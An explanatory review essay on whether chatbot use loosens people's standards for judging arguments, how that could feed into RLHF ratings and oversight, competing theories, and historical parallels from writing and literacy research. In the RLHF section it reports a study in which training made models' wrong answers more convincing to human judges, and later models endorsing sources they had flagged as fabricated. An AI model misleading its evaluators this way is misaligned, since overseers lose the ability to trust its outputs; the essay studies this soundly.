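# How conversational AI might shift the standards people use to judge arguments

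## What a standard for judging arguments is, and how human ratings train AI models

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, usually give reasons, and mostly sound sure. People who rely on them read many machine-written arguments, and some researchers worry that this changes what people accept as good evidence or a convincing argument. This could also affect the models, because AI companies train them partly on human judgments about which answers are better and rely on people to check and correct what they do (oversight). If human judgment became less strict, both training and oversight could suffer.

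*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces checking, so that a reader stops asking what the evidence supports and asks instead "What sounds right, given what is presented to me?" The paper offers a conceptual argument, not measurements. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines behavior more directly, using 27,000 transcripts of chatbot conversations. Novices more often had "invisible failures", conversations that fail but seem to end well. Skilled users had more failures overall, but theirs tended to be visible. Being satisfied with a bad answer is a problem, but the transcripts don't show whether novices judged answers any more strictly before chatbots existed, so it may not be a new one.

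### Cues, weights and a threshold

A standard of judgment is the rule a person applies to decide whether an argument or answer is good enough to accept. The rule is unwritten and describes how the person judges in practice. It has three parts. Cues are the features of an answer that people treat as signs of quality, such as its length, its citations or a confident tone. Each cue has a weight, which is how much it counts toward the judgment. The acceptance threshold is how good the answer must seem overall before the person accepts it.

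Suppose a reader scores answers from 0 to 1 on two cues, evidence and polish, and accepts anything that reaches 0.6 on this formula:

score = 0.6 × evidence + 0.4 × polish

With weights of 0.6 for evidence and 0.4 for polish, an answer with thin evidence (0.4) and excellent polish (0.95) scores 0.24 + 0.38 = 0.62 and passes a threshold of 0.6. A stricter reader, who gives evidence a weight of 0.8 and polish 0.2, would score the same answer at 0.32 + 0.19 = 0.51 and reject it. If the stricter reader's threshold dropped from 0.6 to 0.5, the answer would pass even though the weights hadn't changed.

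A standard can loosen through its weights or its threshold, and the two changes affect people's judgments differently. A lower threshold only makes people accept more answers, while a shift of weight toward polish also makes them reject some they would have accepted before. For example, a plain, well-supported answer with evidence at 0.8 and polish at 0.1 scores 0.66 on the stricter reader's weights and 0.52 on the looser ones, so at a threshold of 0.6 the shift turns an acceptance into a rejection. A study that only counts how often people accept answers could miss this change.

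The idea of cues and weights comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge cannot directly observe a quality, such as whether an answer is right, and has to infer it from imperfect cues. As *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains, the model separates a cue's validity, meaning how well it predicts the hidden quality, from the weight a judge gives it. Citations should get a lot of weight if answers that have them are right more often, and little if they aren't. A reader can therefore start making mistakes without changing how they weigh cues. If polished prose becomes easier to produce, for example, polish may predict accuracy less well than it did, and a reader who gives it the same weight as before will then be giving it too much.

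Researchers can estimate weights by having people judge many items and working out which features affect the verdicts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this with 29,347 ratings of AI answers by 1,396 people, on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt, as measured by a program that compares texts, and 1.93 points for use of lists and headings. Raters also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. The ratings date from late 2023 and the median answer was only 57 words, so longer answers may simply have told people more, and the preference for them doesn't show that raters were gullible.

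Asking people what their weights are works less well. Before rating anything, the participants said how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality and helpfulness. Those priorities barely predicted how much weight they gave to the text features used as proxies for each quality, although they corresponded better to qualities that other raters perceived in the models. A survey could therefore miss a change in standards, because people can sincerely report that they care about facts while the weights in their actual judgments change.

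### Where the threshold sits, and where it should

For the threshold, the usual tool is signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who take advice from an AI. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice a person follows, and the false alarm rate FA is the share of wrong advice. With Φ⁻¹ as the function that turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, the two measures are:

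d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

A high d′ means the person can tell good advice from bad. A high c means the person is reluctant to take advice, whether good or bad, and a negative c means the person leans toward accepting it.

Their data came from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched in only 34 percent of the cases where the AI was right and about 20 percent of those where it was wrong (d′ ≈ 0.43, c ≈ 0.63). People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they were too reluctant to take advice rather than too credulous. In these tasks, such as spotting skin cancer and faked videos, the AI gave a verdict or a probability. People may well respond differently to a chatbot that argues its case in paragraphs.

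A lenient threshold isn't necessarily a bad one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a threshold "too lenient for the stakes" and reflexive suspicion as one too strict, and gives a formula for the best setting. A checker should treat a statement as an error only when the strength of the evidence against it reaches the odds that the statement is true, multiplied by a ratio of the stakes on either side. If the stakes are equal and nine in ten statements are true, the checker should step in only when the signs of error are at least 9 times more likely in a false statement than in a true one. If 99 in 100 are true, the signs should be at least 99 times more likely. Someone who relaxes their standard as AI gets more accurate may therefore be right to do so, and the standard gets worse only if it relaxes further than the accuracy and the stakes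 justify.

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A person who is 80 percent sure of each of 50 verdicts should be right on about 40 of them. Someone who is right on only 30 is overconfident. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right. If 40 answers in a hundred are wrong and the judge accepts 10 of those, the rate is 25 percent, regardless of how the judge rates the 60 correct answers. The rate can rise even when the judge accepts fewer wrong answers in total. If a better model gets only 10 answers in a hundred wrong and the judge accepts 5 of them, the rate doubles to 50 percent, although the judge accepts half as many wrong answers as before.

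### Being misled, and having a changed standard

The reader who accepted the polished answer at 0.62 may have accepted something false. If so, the answer misled the reader but didn't change their standard. They applied the same weights and threshold as before, and a weakly supported answer passed because it was strong on a cue they credit. A standard has changed when the weights or the threshold have moved and stay moved once the AI is gone. A correction can repair a single false belief, but someone whose standard has changed will apply the new one to the next newspaper article, the next memo from a colleague and, if they rate AI outputs, the next rating.

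Health researchers have dealt with changing standards of judgment for decades, because patients with serious illnesses sometimes report a stable or improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, review this work and describe three ways a patient's standard can change. A patient who rates chronic back pain 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain 3 after a kidney stone, because the top of the scale now stands for a worse pain. After a car crash, friendships may come to matter more than physical fitness in a person's idea of a good life. After depression, someone may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health, which changes what they are rating. The kidney stone case resembles a shift in threshold, and the car crash case a shift in weights. The depression case has no counterpart in the two-cue example, but a person who once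 took "a good argument" to mean one that survives objections might similarly come to take it to mean one that is clear and complete.

Such shifts can make scores move in the opposite direction from the real change. Vanier and colleagues describe a 1979 case in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a program designed to make them less so, while interviews suggested that the program had helped. The researchers attributed this discrepancy to a change in the participants' idea of dogmatism. Similarly, if people rate chatbot answers higher this year than last, the answers may have improved or the raters may have become less strict. To tell which, researchers need to have people rate the same answers at both times and include a comparison group that did not use AI in between.

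In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those participants kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used 60 images in the assisted phase and 25 in the unassisted one. A warning about AI errors reduced the carry-over, but people who had AI support still made more errors than people who had none. Testing people after the AI is removed is the right way to look for a lasting change. However, the participants picked up a bias in reading the colors of cells in made-up tissue samples over a short run of trials, which is quite different from a new idea of what counts as a good argument.

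### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that raters are likely to prefer. A rater is anyone who scores or compares model outputs, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, have it write two or more answers to each of many prompts, and ask raters which is better. From these choices they fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number r. Its usual basis is the Bradley–Terry formula:

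P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, and with no gap it predicts an even split. If A leads by 1 point, raters should choose it 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by 2, 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. Then the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how far the main model drifts from where it began.

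The formula does not record why a rater preferred A. Suppose raters see pairs of answers with equally good evidence and choose the more polished one 70 percent of the time. The reward model will learn to score the polished answer about 0.85 higher. If raters then give polish more weight and choose it 80 percent of the time, a reward model fitted to the new choices will score it about 1.39 higher, and training will favor polish more strongly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a hurried human judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training acts directly on that score, which reproduces human judgments along with their errors. In the paper's experiments, training made wrong outputs more convincing.

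RLHF also depends on assumptions about raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*: each rater has a preference about the answer, the rating task captures it, and pooling many raters recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are plausible where one answer is clearly better, but doubtful for questions of value, where people often make up a preference on the spot. Lambert adds that the underlying mathematics treats rewards as fixed, whereas human preferences "constantly drift". RLHF is only one of the methods companies now use in the final stages of training. For mathematics and code, much of that training relies on rewards that a program can verify, so raters' standards matter most where no such check exists.

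### The four links

For chatbot use to weaken AI training through its effect on human standards, four things have to be true. The first is that AI answers contain many of the cues that people trust. The weights on length and lists that Chen and colleagues found are evidence for this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews further evidence from older research on witnesses, which shows that people rely on a speaker's confidence even when the testimony contradicts itself. By itself, this first condition means only that AI answers can mislead people.

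For AI to shift the standard, using it must also cause the change. Testing this requires random assignment or measurements of the same people before and after they start using AI. Comparing heavy and light users isn't enough, because people who were already less demanding about evidence may be more likely to use chatbots. AI use could also raise the standard, if users who have caught a chatbot in a few confident errors become harder to convince.

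The change must then last. It must also spread beyond the chatbot to how people judge other sources, and beyond heavy users to everyone else. An experiment of an hour or two can provide little evidence of that. Researchers would need to follow people for months and examine records of what schools, courts, journals and newspapers accept.

Finally, the shift in standards must affect the ratings used to train and oversee models. A person may judge arguments differently as a paid rater, with written instructions and time to look things up, than at home. Evidence of this effect has to come from the ratings themselves, ideally from the same raters scoring the same outputs years apart.

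Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. An experiment in which confident answers persuade people of false conclusions tells us about the cues, but not whether anyone's standard has changed. A longer chain of claims is also less likely to hold. If each of the four claims had a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 percent.

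## Theories of why fluent AI answers could lower or raise standards

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether AI use should raise or lower people's standards, and on some accounts a person who checks less is being sensible. Few of their arguments rest on measurements of AI users. Most start from how people handle information in general, or from what language models are. The arguments still help interpret the experiments, because each implies different conditions under which standards should change.

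### Reliable answers and the incentive to understand

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes two ways of being justified in a belief. A mathematician who has worked through the proof that transfinite numbers exist has reflective justification, because they understand the reasons for the belief. A commuter who trusts a bridge to hold has only reliabilist justification, because the belief rests on engineering standards that usually work but that the commuter has never read. People have time to work through the reasons for only a fraction of their beliefs, so a society needs both kinds. But Hila thinks knowledge grows and standards improve only where somebody understands the reasons.

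The erosion argument has three premises about individuals:

1. People work to understand a subject largely because they need to understand it to get good results.
2. A reliable model gives them good results without the understanding.
3. People tend to take the easiest route to an answer.

People who rely on the model will therefore come to hold correct answers without knowing the reasons for them. Hila adds that individuals learn partly from the group what counts as adequate justification. Once enough people settle for less, the group's standard drops, and individuals' standards then drop too, perhaps even among those who never use AI. For example, in an office where most analysts hand in AI-written reports they could not defend, a manager who keeps asking for the reasoning slows everyone down and may stop asking.

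According to this argument, the more often models are right, the worse the problem gets, because frequent errors would force people to keep thinking.

The argument is more convincing about what people bother to learn than about what reasoning they accept. Someone who no longer works out the reasons behind a tax rule may still recognize a bad argument for changing it. Standards would fall only if people also lost the habit of telling good reasons from bad. Hila thinks this could happen and would make people worse at overseeing automated systems, but offers no data on whether it is happening.

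Hila also describes how the process might correct itself. If so many people hand their reasoning to AI that reliable knowledge stops growing, the answers will stop being good enough, and people will again have a reason to think for themselves. This depends on Hila's assumption that models only pass on what humans have already reasoned through. AI systems have since proved theorems nobody had proved before, so the supply of reliable answers could keep growing while fewer people understand them, and the correction might never come.

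A simpler reply is that chatbots also make understanding easier. They explain a rule as readily as they state it, and Hila accepts that models could increase understanding if people used them for explanations. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone asks for the reasons, as schools and employers still can.

### Plausible wording in place of evaluation

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc start from the premise that judging a claim means testing it against evidence and objections. They argue that a language model does no such testing and only produces likely text. Yet its answers are fluent and confident, and people take both as signs of accuracy. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues conclude that users can feel that they know something nobody has evaluated, a condition the paper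 calls epistemia.

They support the claim about models by comparing human and machine judgment at seven points. A model begins from text rather than from perception and social life. It splits that text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, while people take in a whole situation. It draws on statistical associations instead of memories and concepts, is not guided by emotions and goals as people are, and relies on correlations where people reason about causes. It must always produce an output, whereas people notice when they are unsure and can decline to judge. Finally, a model has nothing at stake, while people's judgments express their values and have consequences for them.

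A search engine returns a set of documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer that may not show where the sources disagree. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore argue that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, because the user has still skipped the evaluation.

Most of the seven differences concern how a model arrives at an answer, which readers can't see. They matter for human standards because people tend to trust fluency and confidence. The evidence for this tendency comes from research on human speakers, especially witnesses. In one study, participants believed a highly confident eyewitness over a cautious one describing the same accident, but with experience they began to discount confidence that did not match accuracy. People may be able to learn to do the same with chatbots.

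Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object to the comparison behind it, which sets a person with colleagues, instruments, written records and institutions against a model on its own. They point out that people also mistake correlations for causes, misjudge their own confidence and fail to suspend judgment. Human knowledge is reliable largely because practices such as replication and hostile review catch these errors. They therefore argue for examining the whole chain from the prompt to the person accountable for the result.

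Cabitza and Colombo compare a clinician who consults a general chatbot alone with one who uses the same model inside a better system. That system retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visually separate from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. The second clinician must verify and countersign each claim before it enters the medical record. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard additions such as retrieval as partial remedies that can make answers more persuasive without making anyone more responsible for them. Cabitza and Colombo reply that this conclusion follows only if one looks for evaluation inside the model.

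The reply succeeds against the idea that epistemia is built into the technology, since the same model can be used in a careful practice or a careless one. It is less reassuring about ordinary use, because most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract are like the clinician working alone, and nobody makes them countersign anything. Cabitza and Colombo themselves suggest that people who get used to immediate, finished answers may come to see comparing sources as avoidable effort, which would be a change in standards.

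Neither paper explains in much detail why a habit formed with chatbots would spread to how people judge each other. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests it could happen if people come to believe that human thought works like a language model, because speaking fluently may then seem to be all that knowing requires. A teacher might then take a well-formed essay as proof that the student understands. Capraro presents this as a hypothesis with no direct evidence yet, and expects some people to resist the idea, including nurses and therapists, whose work shows them how much of human life is not text.

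### The feeling of clarity

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), published before ChatGPT existed, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gave an account of why people stop checking ideas. People have limited time and can get to the bottom of very few questions, so they need some signal that they have thought enough. A feeling of clarity often serves as that signal, while confusion prompts them to keep thinking. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't, so anything that makes an idea feel clearer than it should can end an inquiry before they find the flaws.

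In this account, the feeling combines the pleasure of seeing scattered facts fall into place with a sense of ease afterward, when a person can quickly sort new cases, explain them and tell others about them. A conspiracy theory supplies both, because it explains almost any event and even the objections to it. Official metrics can also supply both. Nguyen describes a university where test scores from each class fed into departmental learning outcomes and then into the university's "Core Values". Entering the scores gave a strong sense of understanding how everything connected, whether or not the scores measured what students had learned.

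A chatbot's explanation can produce the same feelings through tidy categories, links between ideas and examples that fit the user's own case. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Nguyen compares environments that produce these feelings to an excellent pastry shop, which is bad for a diet even though the baker means no harm. Training on human ratings could strengthen the effect if raters prefer the answers that feel clearest.

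By itself, though, this account explains only how people get misled under a standard they already have. People used clarity as a cue before chatbots, and a reader who stops at a clear but wrong answer may be giving clarity the same weight as always. Nguyen even gives a reason to expect improvement, citing research by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach. They found that ease of processing is a good guide to truth when a person meets more true statements than false ones, and that people can revise how they use it after it misleads them.

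Revision requires people to discover their mistakes. Bridges built on a bad theory fall down, but a bad argument about morality, climate science or the causes of poverty may never produce a failure that a layperson can see. Someone who uses AI for programming would therefore discover mistakes often, while someone who uses it to form political opinions might never discover any. Nguyen calls the idea that clarity ends inquiry a supposition that needs more empirical work. The claim about hidden errors is especially useful because it predicts different results for different subjects.

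### When checking less is reasonable

The formula for the best threshold implies that people may be right to relax their standards as AI answers become more accurate. The argument for this rational deference assumes that checking takes time and that a source with a good record rarely needs it. Hila accepts much of this for human sources, since a commuter crossing a bridge, for example, can't redo the engineering.

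Checking an AI answer is worthwhile when the check saves more time on average than it takes. The average saving is the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check would catch the error and by the time that would be lost to the error. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80 percent of errors, and an error wastes two hours of work. If 20 percent of answers are wrong, each check saves about 19 minutes on average. If only 2 percent are wrong, it saves about 2 minutes, which is less than the check takes. But if an error would waste two eight-hour days, a check saves about 15 minutes even at 2 percent. A person who follows this reasoning should therefore keep checking the answers that matter most.

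One objection to deferring to a chatbot is that it is the wrong kind of source. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, sets out the usual philosophical view that only a person can give testimony, because a speaker must mean to inform, bear responsibility for what they say and be capable of betraying trust. A chatbot would fail on all three counts. People believe each other partly because a speaker can take the blame for getting things wrong, and that reason would not apply to a chatbot. Deferring to one can still be reasonable. People rightly believe automated train announcements, and would go on doing so after learning that no human was speaking. They need such a source to have a good record, so whether it is reasonable to defer to AI depends on how good its record is.

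A model's record includes how it responds to questions it cannot answer correctly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that even when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words are only generated text, not a measure of its confidence. For someone deciding whether to check an answer, it matters more whether such statements appear mostly where the answer would have been wrong.

Guessing does harm because a guess looks to the user like any other answer. Imagine two models that each know the answers to 60 of 100 hard questions, and whose guesses are always wrong. One guesses on half of the remaining 40, so it gives 80 answers, and 25 percent of them are wrong. The other guesses on 5 percent of them, so it gives 62 answers, and about 3 percent are wrong. On easy questions, where both models know 98 answers in 100, the error rates fall to about 1 percent and 0.1 percent. Rarely checking answers could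 therefore be reasonable for one model but not another, or for everyday questions but not specialist ones.

A chatbot that answers single questions well may be less reliable at other work. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models in three professional fields, in over a million trials. The models reliably spotted fabricated statistics when examining them in isolation, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Sometimes a model flagged the fabrication in its reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. A user who has learned to trust a chatbot's facts could trust its summaries of research too much.

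The reason a person relaxes their scrutiny also matters. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) holds that we should judge a reader's level of scrutiny by the evidence the reader has, since no reader can see a system's true reliability. Someone who checked fifty answers and found one error has some reason to trust the system, while someone who relaxed because the answers sounded good does not, even if both use the same model and accept the same true answers.

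For advice with no agreed correct answer, such as whether to change careers, no such record exists. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes degrees of warrant for such advice. It draws on the idea that a conclusion is better supported if its support would survive a wider range of relevant changes in circumstances. A user could roughly test this by asking again with details changed. If changing an irrelevant detail reverses the advice, the user has little reason to defer to it.

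### How people track sources and reasons

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) offer the most optimistic theory about human judgment in *Epistemic Vigilance*. They observe that people gain enormously from communication even though others may be mistaken or lie. Because misinformation would reduce or cancel these gains if listeners could not protect themselves, they infer that humans have evolved mental mechanisms for assessing what others tell them. On this view, people who meet a new kind of source should watch how it performs and adjust how much they trust it.

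Listeners can use these mechanisms to judge the source of a claim or its content. They consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and by age three children already prefer informants who have been accurate before. Listeners also notice when a claim conflicts with their beliefs, and then have to doubt either the speaker or themselves. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people trust each other not to collide because everyone is watching out for others.

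Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that the main function of reasoning is social, helping speakers produce arguments that will convince others and helping listeners assess those arguments. This would explain why people look mostly for reasons that support their own views. It also suggests that people should be able to resist a chatbot's bad arguments when they look at the reasons it gives.

*Under the Influence* (2026) reviews evidence that people are good at tracking how accurate informants are and that they pay attention to incentives. For instance, people find scientific research less credible once they learn it was privately funded. Researchers have also found that people do not automatically believe statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". Older experiments had seemed to show that people believe what they hear by default, because participants who were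 distracted while learning that a statement about a made-up word was false tended to remember it later as true. Sperber and colleagues point out that it didn't matter whether those statements were true.

That finding offers limited reassurance about chatbots. People ask them many idle questions and may put little effort into judging the answers. They also tend to ask about things they don't know, so they may have no beliefs that a false answer would contradict. Tracking accuracy topic by topic takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues accept that people often rely instead on a general impression of trustworthiness, which they can form from a face in a tenth of a second. A chatbot has the same manner on every topic, so a user who has got good recipes from it might also trust it on drug interactions.

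*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) adds that some people turn to AI because they find other people biased or unreliable. It also cites research in which fluent answers often made people less vigilant. Distrusting doctors or journalists is a poor reason to trust a chatbot, because it isn't evidence that the chatbot is accurate.

*Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, by Yuan, Allott and Kissine, describes an experiment that should test one part of the theory. They plan to have 180 people judge general-knowledge statements as true or false, then see conflicting responses from an AI and a human. Some will learn that the AI is more accurate, some that the human is, and the rest will learn nothing about accuracy. If people go by reliability, an AI and a human with the same stated accuracy should have similar effects on their judgments. The researchers have completed only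 the baseline task, with 100 people. Even a positive result would not show how well people judge reliability in daily life, where nobody tells them how accurate their chatbot is.

### When good prose costs nothing

A clear, well-organized report used to take skill and time. Careful people were more likely to put in that effort, so readers could reasonably treat polish as a sign of care. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is harder for some people to produce than for others. Chatbots now let anyone produce polished writing with almost no effort, so a sensible reader will give polish less weight and look for signs that are still hard to fake.

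Suppose half of all reports are careful work. Before chatbots, 80 percent of the careful reports and 20 percent of the careless ones were well written, so a well-written report had an 80 percent chance of being careful. If chatbots raise those shares to 95 and 90 percent, the chance falls to 51 percent, and good writing is almost no evidence of care. The chance that a badly written report is careful rises from 20 to 33 percent. The reader should therefore become stricter with well-written reports and a little more forgiving of badly written ones.

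Nguyen proposes a similar defense against false clarity. People have learned to be suspicious of food that is a little too delicious, because they know companies design it that way, and they could learn the same suspicion of ideas that are too easy to accept.

A good reply to the signalling argument is that if polished text is more likely to come from an AI, and the AI is more accurate than the person who would otherwise have written it, readers have some reason to trust polished text more. The signalling argument also describes a reader who receives a letter or report from someone else, so it applies less well to a person who asks a chatbot a question. That person already knows that the answer will be fluent whether or not it is right, and should give fluency no weight from the start.

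Readers who give less weight to polish need other signs of a good argument. They could look for citations and detailed reasoning, but AI can produce those easily too. A reader who runs out of useful cues could start checking claims directly, which would be a stricter standard. Or they might judge by the writer's reputation instead of the text, which could make them harder on unknown writers and easier on famous ones. Employers and editors face this choice with applications and manuscripts, so researchers could test these possibilities by studying their decisions.

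### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | People ask for reasons less as AI becomes more reliable, and groups that use it heavily expect less from all their members | Users rely on AI but still demand reasons from other sources |
| Epistemia | Users feel they know things they can't support, even when the answers are true | Users of accurate AI can explain and defend what they have accepted |
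| Clarity | People stop inquiring sooner after a clear explanation, especially where mistakes stay hidden | Clear and unclear explanations of equal quality lead to the same amount of checking |
| Rational deference | Checking falls as accuracy rises, and returns when accuracy falls or the stakes rise | Checking stays low after users learn of frequent errors |
| Vigilance | People who catch a source in errors trust it less, particularly on the topics where it failed | Users who have caught errors go on as before |
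| Signalling | Polish counts for less in all writing, including writing by people | The weight people give to polish stays the same or grows |

A drop in checking would fit the first four accounts, so researchers need to test how people respond when the assistant becomes less accurate. Suppose they let people use an accurate assistant for several weeks, then make it worse on a few topics and tell only half the users which answers were wrong. If the users who were told start checking again on those topics, their earlier trust looks like sensible deference by people who were still vigilant. If they keep accepting the assistant's answers, the result would favor the erosion account. Users who weren't told would probably keep trusting the assistant under almost any of the accounts, so researchers can't distinguish the accounts without giving feedback.

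The researchers could then take the assistant away and have both its users and a comparison group that never used it judge arguments by human writers. Signalling predicts that the assistant's users will give polish less weight than the comparison group does. If epistemia spreads beyond chatbots, they should give it more weight, and they might also be quicker to reach a verdict when the evidence is too thin for one. Experiments on suspension of judgment measure this tendency.

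## What writing, print, television and web search did to standards of evidence

Chatbots are too new for anyone to have studied whether they change standards of judgment over a generation, so the longest record comes from older media. Critics and admirers have said that writing, print, television and web search changed what people accept as evidence. These claims are hard to test because each medium spread while much else in people's lives was also changing.

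### Writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents letters and offers them to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust writing will stop using their memories. He says they will read widely without a teacher and "seem to know many things" while remaining mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text gets the same words back every time.

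Socrates wanted people to show that they knew something by answering questions about it, and he feared that readers would settle for having seen the words. Chatbots can answer follow-up questions, which written texts can't, but his worry that people would seem to know more than they do still applies.

The dialogue contains no evidence that standards had fallen, and one passage suggests that speech had similar problems. Just before the story, Socrates says that according to teachers of rhetoric, nobody in the courts cares about truth, only about what is convincing. He cites advice from one of them, Tisias, for a weak but brave man who has assaulted a strong coward. The weak man should ask how someone his size could have attacked someone so big. This argument is false but sounds likely, and a litigant could make it without writing.

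In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), Jack Goody and Ian Watt made the best-known case that writing raised standards of evidence. They began with how communities without writing remember their past. In the Gonja kingdom, in what is now Ghana, people around 1900 said that the founder had seven sons, one for each division of the kingdom. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and people said he'd had five sons. This could happen without anyone lying, because people adjusted the story as they retold it and had no old copy to check it against.

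The Greeks wrote down Homer's poems between about 750 and 650 BC. Readers could then find contradictions and point them out, and within two centuries Greek writers were attacking the old stories. Hecataeus called them "many and in my opinion ridiculous". Thucydides, writing about the war between Athens and Sparta, rejected an earlier historian's dates for prehistoric Athens and relied mainly on his own notes and on eyewitnesses. Goody and Watt thought formal logic also depended on writing. They doubted that anyone could have composed or fully followed arguments as long as those in Plato's *Republic* without it. Goody later wrote more generally that writing encourages skepticism because it gives speech a semi-permanent form that people can go back over.

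David Olson, a psychologist who studies literacy, calls this the "literacy hypothesis". Goody and Watt called their own generalizations tentative, rejected the idea that people without writing think illogically, and doubted that anyone could ever establish whether the alphabet caused the change in Greece or only made it possible.

### Luria's villagers

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria looked for such a change among living people. He led two expeditions to Central Asia, where the government was opening schools and merging farms into collectives. Luria's *The Making of Mind* describes five groups of participants, ranging from illiterate women in remote villages to women studying at a teachers' school. His team talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the test problems gradually, as if they were riddles.

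Some problems were syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. Luria told villagers that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what color the bears there are. One 37-year-old man answered that he had only ever seen a black bear. When Luria pressed him, he said he could believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told people about it, but he had not seen one himself and couldn't say. A young Uzbek who was listening then answered that the bears there are white.

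Luria concluded that the illiterate villagers hadn't learned to use syllogisms, although they reasoned very well about matters they knew. People with some education, sometimes only a year or two, drew the conclusion of a syllogism at once.

The villager's standard was strict. He judged a claim almost entirely by whether the speaker had seen the thing, and a visitor's word wasn't enough. It would be hard for a chatbot to mislead someone with that standard about bears. The educated participants were willing to reason from a premise they couldn't check. Science and law depend on that willingness, but it also makes people easier to lead to a false conclusion through a tidy argument.

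Luria's groups differed in much more than literacy. Many of the collective-farm organizers could barely read, but they planned production, assigned work and dealt with a wider range of people than isolated farmers did. In his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's results, Michael Cole (1976) proposed that the educated participants were applying a way of thinking they already had, not a new one, to the unfamiliar task of answering an experimenter's questions.

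Later evidence supports Cole on syllogisms. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (Dias, Roazzi and Harris, 2005) tested illiterate adults and adults with limited schooling on problems with unfamiliar or false premises. With a minimal prompt, both groups relied on their own experience, as Luria's villagers had. When told to think of the premises as being about a distant planet, they reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. They evidently already had the ability and needed to be told that the question called for it.

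Other differences are harder to remove. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, tested 283 children in Britain, Bolivia and the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola. In one task, children sorted cards by one feature, such as color, and then had to switch to another, such as shape. Among Kunene children over 10, 7 of the 20 who did not attend school kept using the old rule, compared with 1 of the 41 who did attend. The researchers had checked that the children understood the first rule. They say the causal role of schooling still needs confirming, and following an arbitrary rule is very different from weighing evidence. Still, the result suggests that schooling does more than teach children what an experimenter wants.

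### Literacy without schools

Researchers seldom get to study literacy apart from schooling. Smith (1978), in *An Ethnography of Literacy in A Vai Town*, notes that in most countries people who can read also tend to differ from others in schooling, age and status. The Vai of Liberia were an exception. They had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, and people learned it from a friend or relative, outside any school. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole worked among them from 1973 to 1978. According to Spinuzzi's (2018) review of their book about the project, *The Psychology of Literacy*, they designed the study with Luria's expedition in mind.

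*Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, reports that about 20 percent of the Vai could read the Vai script, 16 percent had some literacy in Arabic, mostly for reading the Qur'an, and 6 percent could read English, which they had learned at school. Because some Vai had learned to read without going to school, Scribner and Cole could compare them with people who had done both and people who had done neither.

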